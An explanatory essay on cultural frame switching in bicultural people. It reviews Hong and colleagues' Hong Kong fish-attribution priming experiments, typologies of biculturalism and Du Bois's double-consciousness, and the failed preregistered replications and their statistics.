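# Cultural frame switching in biculturals as a model of holding two worldviews

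## What is cultural frame switching, and what would it mean to hold two worldviews?

In cultural frame switching, something in the situation leads a person to shift from interpreting events through one culture's assumptions to interpreting them through another's. The psychologists Hong, Morris, Chiu and Benet-Martínez gave the idea its current form in a 2000 article. They quote a Mexican American who remembered being Mexican at home, American at school, and Mexican again after coming home in the afternoon.

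Cultural frame switching is said to change how a person interprets events, as well as how they behave. Most people already speak differently to a grandmother than to a teacher. Benet-Martínez and Haritatos (2005), in *Bicultural Identity Integration (BII)*, describe switching as a move between "different culturally based interpretative lenses", so a pupil may see the same event differently at home and in the classroom. If a classmate drops out of the school play, the pupil may conclude that she is unreliable or never cared much for acting. Psychologists call this internal attribution, which means explaining behaviour by a person's own dispositions. Or the pupil may conclude that the girl's family needs her in the evenings. This is external attribution, which means explaining behaviour by pressure from the group or the situation. In experiments with drawings of a fish swimming ahead of its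 group, Hong and colleagues used the balance between internal and external attribution as a sign of which culture's assumptions a person was applying.

In cultural frame switching, a frame is a set of linked concepts and implicit theories through which a person interprets events. An implicit theory is an assumption that someone relies on without stating it, for example that people mostly do what they want to do. A cue is anything that brings one of the two cultures to mind, such as a language, a flag or a relative's voice on the phone.

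Who counts as bicultural is less settled. In *Biculturalism Unpacked*, Nguyen and Benet-Martínez (2007) ask whether a European American who eats Mexican food, speaks Spanish and has a Mexican American spouse is bicultural. A loose definition, based on family background or what people call themselves, includes a large share of the American population. The strict definition, which they adopt, requires a person to have internalised two cultures, not just learned about a second one. A traveller who has read that guests take off their shoes will remember to do it, while someone who has internalised the custom feels uncomfortable at the sight of shoes on the carpet. Frame switching is interesting only under the strict definition, because the traveller has just one way of seeing things and some extra information.

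Nguyen and Benet-Martínez add that "bicultural" can apply to any pair of cultures, including professional ones, although they discuss only ethnic cultures. This broad use of the term leaves some room to ask about worldviews. A worldview is a connected set of concepts, assumptions and standards of evidence that guides judgement over a wide range of questions. One person might understand two accounts of advanced AI as their adherents do, one on which it will probably escape human control and another on which it is one more technology that institutions will learn to manage. The analogy with the pupil is imperfect because much of a culture consists of practices, and practices don't contradict each other. A family that dines at six isn't disagreeing with a family that dines at ten. The two accounts of AI, however, include claims about the same future, at least some of which can't both be true.

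### Older descriptions of life with two cultures

The most famous description of holding two worldviews long predates the experiments. In *The Souls of Black Folk*, Du Bois (1903) wrote of the Black American's "double-consciousness", a sense of "always looking at one's self through the eyes of others", and of a "two-ness" of "two souls, two thoughts, two unreconciled strivings". *"Two-ness," Identity, and Agency in Du Bois's Souls*, a philosophical paper, distinguishes these ideas, which readers often conflate. It treats double-consciousness as a matter of whose eyes one sees oneself through, and two-ness as a problem of self-respect in which many non-White Americans can neither embrace nor reject their American identity without disrespecting themselves. On this reading, Du Bois's solution is for them to contest and reinterpret their racial identities, so that they can reshape flawed American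 ideals into ones they can endorse with their self-respect intact.

Du Bois described the aim as a merger. The divided person longs to form "a better and truer self" without losing either of the older ones. This is a demanding standard for combining two outlooks, since it rules out letting one replace the other or weakening both in a compromise.

Double-consciousness, though, differs from frame switching. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Double Consciousness*, the surrounding society imposes the two-ness Du Bois describes, and it carries psychic danger. (The same entry notes that Du Bois seems not to have used the term in print after 1903.) *The Future of Double Consciousness* (Davis and Hawkins, 2024) examines two attempts by philosophers to widen the idea by finding moral and epistemic value in cultivating double-consciousness from other social positions, including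 racially dominant ones. But a person who takes up a second theory about technology has usually chosen to do so, can drop it with little consequence, and does not face the contempt from onlookers that Du Bois's subject does.

Psychologists also came to the subject by studying migrants. In the traditional view of acculturation, the process of adapting to a new culture, migrants moved towards the mainstream culture and away from their own. Nguyen and Benet-Martínez call equating acculturation with assimilation "simply flawed". They favour the psychologist John Berry's 1990 model, which separates how far a person keeps up their culture of origin from how far they take part in the mainstream one. Someone can do both, either one alone, or neither. Berry called doing both "integration", a word that later writers have used for several quite different things.

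The change from one line to two also matters for measurement. A typical item on the older scales asked people whom they associated with, and the answers ran from "mostly" their own ethnic group to "mostly" the dominant group, with "both equally" in the middle. A person with many friends in both groups ticks the middle, but a person with hardly any friends in either may tick it too, and both then get the same score. Some researchers later subtracted one culture's score from the other's and read a result near zero as biculturalism, but this method also fails to distinguish the two people.

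Once people could score high on both cultures, researchers wanted to know how they used the two. LaFromboise, Coleman and Gerton (1993) described two modes, alternation and fusion. People who alternate shift between their two cultures as the situation requires, and according to the model they can become competent in both without choosing one over the other. People in the fusion mode live by a third culture formed by mixing the two, with Chicano culture as the usual example. Fusion applies to individuals an old idea about whole societies, the belief that different groups can form one homogeneous group to which each contributes equally. Social scientists call this belief the "fusion model", according to *Melting Pot* in the Encyclopedia of Cross-Cultural School Psychology.

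For *Variations in Bicultural Identification Among African-American and Mexican-American Adolescents*, Phinney and Devich-Navarro (1997) interviewed 46 Mexican American and 52 African American students at ethnically diverse high schools in Southern California about their sense of being ethnic, American and bicultural. The students also completed questionnaires on identity, self-concept and anxiety. The interviews yielded three patterns: blended biculturals, alternating biculturals and separated adolescents. Both the blended and the alternating students felt positively about their two cultures, but only the alternating students saw a conflict between them. Strength of ethnic identity and strength of American identity were generally uncorrelated, as one would expect if the two vary independently, but not if one identity replaces the other.

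This is useful evidence of variety, but it comes from 98 teenagers in one region, sorted by researchers who read their interviews. There was little other research to compare it with. When Benet-Martínez and Haritatos searched the psychological literature on biculturalism from 1954 onwards, they found 55 publications. Of these, 28 were actual studies, including 8 case studies or ethnographies.

### Competence and identification

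The labels "blended" and "alternating" have a further problem. In *Bicultural Identity Integration*, Huynh, Nguyen and Benet-Martínez (2011) explain that "blended" describes how people see themselves while "alternating" describes what they do, so classifying people as one or the other forces a needless choice. Their example is someone who feels they are a product of both Jewish and American culture, identifies as Jewish American, and speaks English or Yiddish depending on the company. This person has a blended identity and alternating behavior, without any tension between the two. Nguyen and Benet-Martínez make the same point with a bisexual person whose identity feels undivided but who behaves differently among heterosexual and homosexual friends.

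If blending and alternating are not mutually exclusive, watching someone switch does not show whether that person feels like one self or two. This is a serious problem for the typologies, and later theorists have mostly stopped sorting people into types. Benet-Martínez and her collaborators moved to bicultural identity integration (BII), a self-report measure of how compatible and overlapping biculturals perceive their two cultural identities to be. *More Than the Sum of Its Parts* (West, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) treats hybridizing, integrating and frame switching as separate processes by which people negotiate their cultures, each with its own effects on thinking and motivation.

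Other early typologies distinguished between being competent in a culture and identifying with it, a distinction that has held up better. Ramirez (1984), working with Latinos in the United States, separated people who were competent in and committed to both cultures from those who were competent in both but committed to only one. Birman (1994) added people who could operate in both cultures but identified with neither. Huynh and colleagues compare the two schemes, and Nguyen and Benet-Martínez add that Birman also allowed for people who identify only with the mainstream culture but did not describe them in detail. The schemes compare roughly as follows.

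| Competent in both cultures, and identifies with | Ramirez's label | Birman's label |
|---|---|---|
| both | synthesized | blended |
| the mainstream culture only | functional, mainstream orientation | possible, but not described in detail |
| the ethnic culture only | functional, Latino orientation | integrated |
| neither | none | instrumental |

The word "integrated" is ambiguous, because Birman uses it for people who identify with one culture and Berry uses it for people who identify with both. Birman also describes "explorers", who behave according to the dominant culture but identify only with their ethnic one. A person's behaviour and identification can therefore favour different cultures. They can also differ across areas of life. Nguyen and Benet-Martínez describe, for example, a Mexican American who speaks mostly Spanish, lives in a largely Mexican neighbourhood and takes great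 pride in American culture.

The instrumental type doesn't clearly fit the strict definition of a bicultural. Someone who handles two cultures well but identifies with neither might have internalised both without feeling at home in either group, or might only have learned how to behave in them. We can't tell which from competence alone. The difference is much like that between believing a theory and being able to explain it.

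Competence in a culture corresponds to fluency in a worldview, which is the ability to state and reason from it as its adherents do, whether or not one believes it. Identification with a culture corresponds less closely to commitment to a worldview, because identifying with a culture means counting oneself among its people, while being committed to a worldview means taking it as true, or at least letting it decide what one expects and does. A man who stopped believing in God at twenty may sincerely call himself Catholic all his life. Studies of cultural identity would correctly record his identification but would not measure what he believes about God.

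### Four ways to stand towards two worldviews

With fluency and commitment separated, a person who can speak for two opposed worldviews might be in any of four positions.

A person may be fluent in both worldviews but committed to only one. The standard example is a convert. She can still argue for her old view as persuasively as before, perhaps better than people who never left it, but her expectations come from the new view no matter who she is with. She corresponds to Ramirez's functional type.

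Another position is to be fluent in both worldviews but committed to neither, like a historian of religion who can explain a schism from either side and belongs to no church. This corresponds to Birman's instrumental type. It is also the position that a single scale hides most. Someone who marks the midpoint between two accounts of AI risk might be strongly committed to both or to neither.

A person might also be committed to each worldview in turn, sincerely reasoning from the first in one setting and from the second in another. Nguyen and Benet-Martínez quote a writer who sounds like this, who describes herself as "a communion of different cultural beings" with identities that "diverge and converge according to the need of the moment". This position is the closest to the popular picture of biculturals. It is also the oddest philosophically, because it is unclear whether such a person believes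 two incompatible things, believes one thing at a time, or has no settled belief on the matter.

Finally, the person might be committed to one view made from both. Fusion in LaFromboise, Coleman and Gerton's sense is a cultural model for this, and Du Bois's "better and truer self" is a more ambitious one. The combined view would need answers to the questions on which its two sources disagree, and a person could feel that the sources go well together without having those answers.

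Switching is compatible with all four cases. The convert may use her old vocabulary among old friends out of tact, the historian may switch as part of his job, and someone with a single combined view may stress different parts of it to different audiences. We could tell the four apart by having each person bet on the same questions in different settings. The convert's bets should stay the same, as should those of the person with a combined view, who could also explain what each source contributed to them. The bets of the person committed to each worldview in turn should change with the setting. The historian may bet reluctantly, or on grounds that come from neither tradition.

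Alternation is also harder to sustain on some questions than on others. Benet-Martínez and Haritatos quote a 19-year-old Indian American who is proud of being bicultural but also confused by it, because the two cultures have very different views on dating and marriage and "you have to choose one or the other". A student can follow one set of manners at home and another at college for years, but a decision about whom to marry applies in both places.

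## How did Hong and colleagues produce frame switching in experiments, and how did they explain it?

The experiments on frame switching grew out of a study by Morris and Peng (1994), *Culture and Cause*, in which American and Chinese participants explained why one fish was swimming apart from a group. Americans tended more towards internal explanations, such as that the fish was leading the others, and Chinese participants towards external ones, such as that the others were chasing it. Fish suit this purpose because viewers can't read a fish's face and don't know what it wants, so they have to rely on general assumptions about individuals and groups.

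The two nationalities differed in how they explained social events but not physical ones. If Chinese participants preferred external causes in general, the two groups should have differed on both. Morris and Peng argued that people acquire implicit theories specifically about social behaviour, partly from experience and partly from their upbringing. The theory that behaviour comes from a person's dispositions would then be more common in individualist cultures than in collectivist ones. Consistent with this, when reporters covered the same crimes, those writing in English put more weight on the criminal's dispositions and those writing in Chinese put more on his situation.

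Culture is hard to isolate by comparing countries. Kobayashi and Madrid-Morales (2025), in *Are Hong Kongese still bicultural?*, point out that countries may also differ in their political systems, institutions and physical surroundings, any of which might explain why their inhabitants answer differently. The psychologist Ying-yi Hong and her colleagues tried to get around this by reminding people with similar backgrounds of different cultures. Hong told the Illinois News Bureau that they studied "how cultures move within a person's mind".

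### The Hong Kong experiments

Hong and colleagues used cultural priming, in which researchers show people symbols of one culture and then measure their judgements on an apparently unrelated task. Hong Kong suited this method because Britain had governed the territory for more than 150 years, and its students typically grew up in Chinese families while receiving a Western education. The researchers presumed that the students were bicultural because of this background, which is weaker evidence than the strict definition calls for.

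Hong, Morris and colleagues (2000) brought together three of these studies in *Multicultural Minds*, with 303 undergraduates, 75 undergraduates and 234 school pupils. Hong, Chiu and Kung had already published the two fish studies in a 1997 book chapter. The accounts of the fish studies differ on the number of pictures, the control condition, how the researchers assigned students to groups and the direction of the rating scale. The procedure and figures here come from Kobayashi and Madrid-Morales, who obtained the original materials with Hong's help and reprinted the 1997 results.

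They report that the 303 undergraduates saw one of three sets of pictures on a large screen at the front of the classroom. One set showed eight Chinese icons, such as the Great Wall and a dragon, and another showed eight American icons, including Mickey Mouse and the Statue of Liberty. A control group saw natural phenomena such as clouds. Everyone then looked at a picture of one fish swimming in front of a group and marked a 12-point scale, which ran from very confident that the other fish were chasing it to very confident that it was leading them. A high score therefore means an internal explanation, whereas in the 2000 article it means an external one.

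The researchers asked the 75 undergraduates to explain the fish's behaviour in their own words rather than on a scale, and coders sorted the answers into internal and external explanations. This is a useful check because the students had to think of an explanation themselves, whereas a scale from "leading" to "chased" presents both ideas to them.

| Pictures the students saw | Mean rating by 303 students (12 = most internal) | Internal explanations among 75 students |
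|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 6.28 | 52% |
| Neutral | 6.74 | 72% |
| American | 7.22 | 84% |

The three groups fell in the predicted order on both measures. Reversing the ratings does not exactly reproduce the values charted in the 2000 article, but the order is the same there. The effect on the ratings is fairly small, with a gap of 0.94 of a point, or 0.38 standard deviations, between the Chinese and American groups. If the ratings are roughly bell-shaped, a student picked at random from the American group would give a more internal answer than one picked from the Chinese group about 61 times in 100, compared with 50 if the pictures had no effect.

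All three means are also within a point of 6.5, the middle of the scale. The term "frame switching" suggests someone who sees a leader after looking at the Statue of Liberty and a fugitive after looking at the Great Wall. We can't tell from the means whether a few students reacted that strongly or many became slightly more or less confident in the reading they would have given anyway. Each student saw only one set of pictures, so the researchers inferred switching from differences between groups without observing it in any individual.

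The effect is larger for the open-ended explanations, at 0.72 standard deviations, but it comes from a small sample. If the three groups had 25 students each, the percentages would correspond to 13, 18 and 21 students giving internal explanations, a difference of eight students between the Chinese and American groups.

According to Kobayashi and Madrid-Morales, the original researchers assigned whole classes to a condition, so everyone in a room saw the same pictures. Students in one class may resemble each other, for example because of their subject or the hour of the lesson. An analysis that treats them as unrelated individuals will make the result look more certain than it is.

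The 234 school pupils read a story about an overweight boy who ate cake at a buffet with his friends, although a doctor had advised him to avoid sugary food. Pupils who had seen Chinese icons gave more weight to external pressures on the boy than pupils who had seen American icons. The researchers found no reliable difference in the weight the two groups gave to causes within the boy himself.

Although the external ratings moved as predicted, this null result matters for interpreting the fish ratings. On the fish scale, a student can't move towards "chased" without moving away from "leading", so a higher rating for one explanation means a lower rating for the other. The pupils rated the two explanations separately, and those who blamed the company more did not blame the boy less. Perhaps the Chinese icons brought an additional consideration to mind without displacing the old one, which would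 be a smaller change than looking through a different lens.

The students might also have guessed what the experimenters wanted. The best defence against this objection, though not a complete one, is that the tasks were indirect. Students who had just looked at eight pictures of American icons could hardly miss the theme, but it is less obvious how they would infer that an American answer is one in which the fish leads. Guessing is easier in the cake story, where pressure from friends is a recognisable explanation, but it still requires a theory about how Americans and Chinese are supposed to explain misbehaviour.

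### Possessing an assumption and being guided by it

To explain how a few pictures could affect what someone thinks about a fish, Hong and colleagues start by rejecting the traditional view of culture. In Stanford Graduate School of Business's *Cultural Lenses Change Business Focus*, Morris describes that view as treating culture like "a permanent contact lens, implanted in your eyes in childhood". If it were right, a person would explain the fish in much the same way whatever was on the classroom screen.

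Hong and colleagues instead propose that people store a culture as a loose network of specific constructs. A construct is a piece of knowledge, such as a category or an implicit theory, that helps people interpret things. "People mostly act on their own wishes" is one construct, and "groups shape what their members do" is another. Someone with long experience of two cultures has two such networks, which may contain conflicting implicit theories.

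According to Hong and colleagues, a person can keep both networks even when they conflict, because possessing a construct is different from being guided by it at a given moment. Conflicting constructs can't guide a person's thinking at the same time, just as a driver who knows how to drive on the left and on the right can do only one at a time. The theory therefore allows a second culture to be added to the first, whereas the older view of acculturation expected the second to replace the first.

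Which construct guides a person depends partly on its accessibility, or how readily it comes to mind. Aydinli and Bender (2015), in *Cultural Priming as a Tool to Understand Multiculturalism and Culture*, distinguish temporary accessibility, which comes from a cue in the present situation, from chronic accessibility, which builds up through repeated use. In their example, a child who keeps meeting situations that call for modesty uses the idea often, until it comes to mind by default, even when the situation doesn't particularly call for it.

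Cues work through spreading activation. When one item in memory becomes active, some of the activation passes to the items linked with it, and from those to others. When a student sees the Statue of Liberty, it activates her idea of America, which activates ideas she associates with America, perhaps including freedom and people who go their own way. When she sees the drawing of the fish a minute later, the assumption that individuals act on their own wishes is already partly active, and she uses it to interpret the drawing. This can happen without her noticing. Other cues she associates with America, such as the English language, should work the same way.

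The control group looked at clouds and received no cultural cue, so on this account their answers should reflect whatever is chronically accessible to them. Their mean rating fell almost exactly midway between those of the other two groups. In their open explanations they were nearer to the American group, but with about 25 students per group the difference amounts to two students, which is too few to conclude that Hong Kong undergraduates were Western by default.

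Hong and colleagues took most of this explanation from general research on priming. In a 1977 experiment, Higgins, Rholes and Jones exposed people to words such as "adventurous" or "reckless" and later had them read about a man who planned to cross the Atlantic in a sailing boat. Readers judged him more favourably after the flattering words. Both words could describe him, and people tended to apply the one they had seen recently. Hong and colleagues extended this idea from single words to a culture's assumptions. Instead of word lists, they used icons that don't state those assumptions.

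The borrowed idea of accessibility does not by itself explain why a prime should change the student's reading of the fish but not that of the traveller who has only read about his second culture. Priming can only activate knowledge that a person has, so the theory requires biculturals to have stored knowledge of both cultures, but the traveller has such knowledge too. A dragon might remind him that Chinese observers often explain behaviour by the group, and spreading activation could reach that fact as easily as it reaches the student's own assumptions. To explain the difference, the theory also needs an account of internalisation.

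Other psychologists doubt that people must internalise two cultures to switch frames. Aydinli and Bender describe Daphna Oyserman's view of culture as situated cognition, which holds that every society teaches its members to think in terms of both individuals and groups, and the situation brings out one or the other. On this view, people with a single culture can make similar shifts. Researchers who study this often use a pronoun task, in which participants read a story and circle either words like "I" and "me" or words like "we" and "us".

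The two theories can explain much of the same evidence. If seeing Mickey Mouse makes a student think about individuals and seeing the Great Wall makes him think about collective effort, his answers may shift without his switching between an American and a Chinese network. A better test would compare biculturals with people who recognise the same icons but have lived in only one of the cultures. If the icons affected both groups equally, there would be little reason to attribute the effect to having internalised two cultures.

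### When an accessible idea does not apply

An idea that is already on someone's mind affects their next judgement only if it is also applicable, meaning that it fits the thing being judged well enough. Higgins and his colleagues found that priming people with words unrelated to the sailor's behaviour did not change their opinion of him.

Hong and colleagues tested its role in cultural priming in 2003, again with fish. According to Kobayashi and Madrid-Morales, some Hong Kong undergraduates saw a lead fish in a different colour from the fish behind it, and others saw fish that were all the same colour. They reasoned that a theory about how groups affect individuals applies only if the viewer sees an individual facing a group, and that a viewer may see matching fish as just a shoal.

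When the lead fish stood out from the others, students who had seen American icons gave fewer external explanations than both the students who had seen Chinese icons and the control group. The icons made no detectable difference when the fish all looked alike. The priming presumably activated the same ideas in both versions, so its effect also depended on how the fish were drawn.

If the patriotic pictures had only created a mood, I would expect it to affect answers about both drawings, so this result favours an explanation based on specific ideas. It also counts against the view that students were trying to please the experimenters, because they had as much reason to do so with one drawing as with the other. However, only the American icons shifted answers away from the control group's, whereas in the earlier fish studies the control group's answers had fallen between those of the two icon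 groups.

If priming requires a lead fish that stands out, as the 2003 finding suggests, the lead fish in the 1997 picture must have stood out enough to prime participants. This is hard to check because Kobayashi and Madrid-Morales found the published picture blurry and could not get a sharper version.

Applicability makes the theory more precise, because researchers can use it to predict which drawings should produce an effect, but it also makes the theory easier to defend when an experiment fails. A researcher who finds no effect can always suggest afterwards that the idea did not apply, that participants lacked the relevant knowledge, or that they noticed the cue and reacted against it. Any of these might be true, so a failure counts against the theory only if the experimenters ruled them out beforehand. This became important when later researchers could not reproduce the effect.

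### Loose networks and worldviews

Hong and colleagues start from the premise that people internalise a culture as a loose network of ideas rather than as an integrated worldview or a single set of values. If they are right, a cue brings a few linked ideas to mind while the rest of the culture may stay in the background, so the students' switching is not generally a move between an American worldview and a Chinese one.

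Their experiments fit this premise but could hardly have refuted it. The three Hong Kong studies all measured one kind of judgement, the balance between internal and external causes. The researchers did not test whether students who became more inclined to see one fish as leading the others also changed their views on filial duty, religion or what makes a good argument. The results therefore cannot show whether a whole worldview switched or only one assumption did. Morris and Peng's finding that nationality affected social explanations but not physical ones gives some independent support to the second possibility.

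The elements of the network must also be connected to some extent. A picture of Mickey Mouse contains nothing about the causes of behaviour, so if it affects how someone explains a fish's behaviour, some path in memory must link the picture to ideas about causes. Aydinli and Bender call this kind of priming top-down because the icon activates general knowledge of the culture, which then activates particular norms, values and beliefs. The pronoun task instead starts by activating one particular element.

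The links in such a network are associations. Salt makes people think of pepper, but a fact about salt implies nothing about pepper. In a worldview, some claims support others, and this may be the most important difference between the two. For example, an economist might hold that governments should seldom intervene in markets because markets correct their own mistakes. If she stops believing that markets correct themselves, she has a reason to reconsider her view of intervention. In an associative network, the two ideas might keep bringing each other to mind for years after she had lost her reason for connecting them.

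A person could therefore have all the associations of a worldview with very little of its reasoning. Hearing an old teacher's name might remind the economist of enough terms, examples and suspicions to change what she notices in a newspaper story. This would be frame switching in Hong and colleagues' sense. The fish experiments don't show whether she could still defend the view, or would notice that it contradicts what she said last week.

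The rule that conflicting constructs can't guide thinking together also needs care. It is plausible for quick interpretation, where one reading of a drawing crowds out another. But we can infer little from it about someone who deliberately compares how well two theories fit the evidence, because she is then thinking about the theories as well as with them. The fish scale could not have detected this kind of thought, since participants had to choose one position between two explanations. In the cake story, participants gave more weight to external pressure without giving less to the boy's dispositions.

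Hong and colleagues add that people can also manage their own cues, in effect priming themselves, rather than only responding to whatever they are shown. A migrant who wants to adapt quickly can surround herself with the symbols and people of her new country, while an expatriate who wants to keep thinking as he did at home can keep its music, food and newspapers around him.

This claim extends the theory, and the Hong Kong experiments did not test it, because the researchers chose the pictures. It is plausible, though, and chronic accessibility makes it more important than it first seems. One evening with old friends may bring one set of assumptions to mind for a few hours. Someone who spends every evening that way gets more practice using those assumptions and less using the others, until the old friends' way of seeing things comes to mind even when the friends aren't there.

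## Has the cultural priming effect been replicated?

The most thorough attempt so far to repeat the Hong Kong fish studies found no effect. Kobayashi and Madrid-Morales ran six experiments between 2017 and 2022, with 2,671 people in their final samples, compared with 378 in the two original studies. They preregistered all six, committing to their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance. This makes it harder to try several analyses and report only the one that worked, which researchers can do without meaning to.

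The first experiment was the closest to the original. Students in Hong Kong classrooms looked at the 1997 pictures of American icons, Chinese icons or clouds, wrote ten statements about American culture, Chinese culture or clouds, and then completed both of the original fish tasks, the open explanation and the rating. The average ratings fell in the same order as in 1997, but the gap between the students who saw American icons and those who saw Chinese icons was only 0.17 of a point on the 12-point scale, down from 0.94. The difference in the open explanations went the other way, with 92% of the students who had seen Chinese icons giving an internal explanation, compared with 85% of those who had seen American icons. Neither difference was statistically significant.

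In each later experiment the researchers changed something that might have hidden the effect. For Experiment 2 they switched to a set of pictures from 2016. Ng, Ng and Ye had developed these because they thought the older Chinese icons were too nationalistic and the Western ones too American. For Experiment 3 the researchers recruited people aged 30 or over, who had grown up closer to the colonial period. From Experiment 4 onwards they used the 2003 drawing, in which the lead fish stands out from the group. In Experiments 2 to 4 they let participants choose between English and Chinese, but in the last two they fixed the language in case it was cancelling out the effect of the pictures.

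The table gives the difference between the Chinese and Western groups in standard deviations. Negative numbers are in the predicted direction. On this scale, the 1997 results were −0.38 for the ratings and −0.72 for the open explanations.

| Experiment | Final sample | Pictures, fish and language | Ratings | Open explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2017) | 369 students, in class | 1997 pictures, redrawn fish, English | −0.07 | 0.20 |
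| 2 (2019) | 434 students, online | 2016 pictures, redrawn fish, either language | 0.29 | −0.02 |
| 3 (2019) | 330 people aged 30 or over, online | as in Experiment 2 | −0.10 | −0.15 |
| 4 (2021) | 565 people aged 18 to 39, online | 2016 pictures, lead fish stands out, either language | −0.08 | 0.01 |
| 5 (2022) | 451 people aged 18 to 25, in class and online | as in Experiment 4, English only | 0.17 | 0.10 |
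| 6 (2022) | 522 people aged 18 to 65, online | as in Experiment 4, Chinese only | 0.00 | 0.05 |

Only one of the twelve differences was statistically significant, and it was in the opposite direction to the one predicted. In Experiment 2, students who had seen Chinese icons gave ratings 0.58 of a point more internal than students who had seen Western icons. An exploratory analysis of the students who took Experiment 5 in class found a similar reversal. Some of these students may have reacted against the Chinese icons, but with twelve comparisons, one significant result by chance would not be surprising.

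Averaged over the six experiments, the difference was 0.035 for the ratings, with a standard error of 0.047, and 0.036 for the open explanations, with a standard error of 0.049. These give 95% confidence intervals of −0.057 to 0.127 for the ratings and −0.060 to 0.132 for the explanations. The original values of −0.38 and −0.72 are far outside these intervals. The largest effect within the intervals in the direction the theory predicts is about 0.06 standard deviations, less than a sixth of the original effect on ratings.

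These intervals assume that the true effect was the same in all six experiments. Dropping that assumption would widen them but could not bring the average near −0.38, because no experiment found a rating difference beyond −0.10. The experiments were also large enough that, by the researchers' own calculations, each had a 70% to 90% chance of detecting a rating effect as large as the one in 1997. If an effect of that size had been present every time, the chance of missing it in all six would be about 1 in 30,000.

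The replications have some weaknesses. The researchers excluded 251 people from Experiments 1 and 5 who had apparently taken part in similar studies before, which was sensible but not preregistered. They also left out the story about the boy and the cake, so their results apply only to the fish task.

### How certain was the 1997 result?

If we treat the 303 students who gave ratings as unrelated individuals in three equal groups, the 95% interval for the original effect runs from about 0.10 to 0.66 standard deviations in the predicted direction. The true effect could therefore have been quite small even if the study was sound.

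But the researchers assigned the students by class, and classmates tend to answer alike. The design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, measures the resulting loss of information, where m is the number of students in a class and ρ is the share of the variation in answers that lies between classes. If each class had 25 students and ρ were 0.05, a modest amount of resemblance, the design effect would be 1 + 24 × 0.05 = 2.2, and the 303 students would provide about as much information as 138 students whose answers were independent. The interval would then run from 0.79 in the predicted direction to 0.03 in the opposite direction, so it would include zero.

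These numbers are only an illustration, because Kobayashi and Madrid-Morales do not report how many classes there were or whether the 1997 analysis accounted for them. In their own study, they assigned students individually, which gives more precise estimates and should have made a real effect easier to detect.

The smaller study, with open-ended explanations, is easier to check. *New evidence finds young people in Mainland China are now bicultural* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a newer priming study, and its *Supplemental Materials* list 25 students in each of the three 1997 groups. With 13, 18 and 21 internal explanations in those groups, a chi-square test that treats every student as independent gives a p-value of 0.046, just under the usual limit of 0.05. Almost any adjustment for similarities between students in the same class would raise it above that limit. If each group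 was a single class of 25, no adjustment could separate an effect of the pictures from an ordinary difference between the three classes.

### Explanations for the failure

Kobayashi and Madrid-Morales think the most likely explanation is that Hong Kong has changed. They cite polls in which the share of people identifying as Chinese in a broad sense fell between 1997 and 2021, from 31.6% to 8.1% among 18- to 29-year-olds and from 41.6% to 29.8% among those aged 30 or over. Participants in Experiment 4 also rated Western culture as a stronger influence on them than Chinese culture (4.95 versus 4.55 on a 7-point scale).

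The polls measure identification, though, and someone can stop calling herself Chinese without losing the assumptions she grew up with. A rating of 4.55 out of 7 also doesn't suggest that Chinese influence has disappeared. Experiment 3 fits this explanation least well. Its participants averaged 43 years of age in 2019, so they belong roughly to the generation that took part in the original studies, and the icons had no detectable effect on them either. Kobayashi and Madrid-Morales suggest that people may need continuing exposure to both cultures. That may be so, but they proposed it after seeing the result. Participants in Experiments 4 and 6 who scored above the median on both a Chinese and a Western cultural self did not respond detectably more than the rest.

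As further evidence of change, the two researchers point out that ratings were more internal in all six experiments than in 1997. But they had to use different drawings of the fish, which may explain some of the difference. The high ratings don't explain the missing effect either. If most people already see a leader, American icons can't make their ratings much more internal, but Chinese icons could still make them much less so. And in Experiment 5 the Western group's average was 7.31, almost the same as the American group's 7.22 in 1997.

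Saying that the effect vanished because Hong Kong people are no longer bicultural also risks being circular. Kobayashi and Madrid-Morales define biculturals as people who can switch between cultural frames in response to a prime. Under that definition, a failed experiment shows only that the participants were not bicultural, and no experiment could show that biculturals don't switch. To test the effect, researchers have to identify biculturals some other way, such as by their upbringing or what they know of each culture, and then check whether they switch.

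Participants probably thought about the culture even if the pictures were out of date, because they also had to write about it. Young people in Hong Kong may no longer recognise Mr Bean, or may not connect a cartoon of the Monkey King with Chinese culture. But participants in Experiment 1 wrote ten statements about the culture, and those in the later experiments wrote about how it affected their daily lives.

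Online testing is not a much better explanation, because all of Experiment 1 and more than half of Experiment 5 took place in classrooms. In Experiments 4 and 6, the researchers recorded how often people left the page, and the effect was no clearer among those who seldom left. Showing the same icons to a whole class on a large screen, as in the original study, remains untested. If the effect depends on that, it is much narrower than the theory implies, because spreading activation shouldn't require other viewers.

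The remaining possibility is that the original findings were false positives. Kobayashi and Madrid-Morales consider this implausible, citing successful studies from 2002 and 2003 and two later ones with consistent results. I don't find this persuasive. The four people who wrote *Multicultural Minds* also wrote the 2003 study, and two of them, Benet-Martínez and Morris, worked on the 2002 study. The two later studies did not set out to replicate the effect on attribution.

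Researchers who often publish together share materials, habits of analysis and a stake in the outcome. That doesn't make their results wrong, and their experience may help them get a delicate method to work where newcomers fail. *A creative destruction approach to replication* (Tierney, Hardy and colleagues, 2021) argues that in psychology usually only the original laboratory pursues a question, and that such laboratories are biased towards confirming their own theories. It cites a replication rate of 36% for psychology as a whole.

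Selective publication can produce a run of successes without any dishonesty. With 25 people per group, two groups must differ by nearly 0.6 standard deviations for the difference to be significant. If the real effect is small, a study of that size will reach significance only when it happens to overestimate the effect, and journals are more likely to publish significant results. The six failures are inconsistent with an effect as large as the one first reported, at least in present-day Hong Kong, but a tiny effect would be consistent with both the failures and the early findings.

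### A reported success

Wang and colleagues, however, report that they replicated the effect in Hong Kong. They recruited 107 students by email through the Chinese University of Hong Kong and showed them American icons, Chinese icons or scenes from nature. Students who saw American icons attributed the behaviour of cartoon fish more to internal causes than those who saw Chinese icons did. The difference was 1.48 standard deviations (95% interval 0.92 to 2.04), almost four times the original effect on ratings.

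Chance can't plausibly explain the difference between this result and the six failures, so the samples, methods or analyses must differ somehow. Wang and colleagues did not preregister their study. They also measured attribution differently, by averaging ten ratings, five for each of two cartoons. According to their *Supplemental Materials*, one of the five questions was whether the fish was leading or being chased, much like the 1997 scale. On that question alone, the averages were 3.00 and 2.63 on a 5-point scale, a gap of about 0.6 standard deviations. So the measure explains part of the effect's unusual size, but even 0.6 is larger than the effect in the original study.

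The studies also differed in whom they excluded. Kobayashi and Madrid-Morales removed students who were not local to Hong Kong, 61 in the first experiment and 160 in the fifth. Wang and colleagues report excluding participants for failed attention checks and unusual response times, but not for coming from elsewhere. If their sample included mainland students, the result would be weaker evidence about local Hong Kong students.

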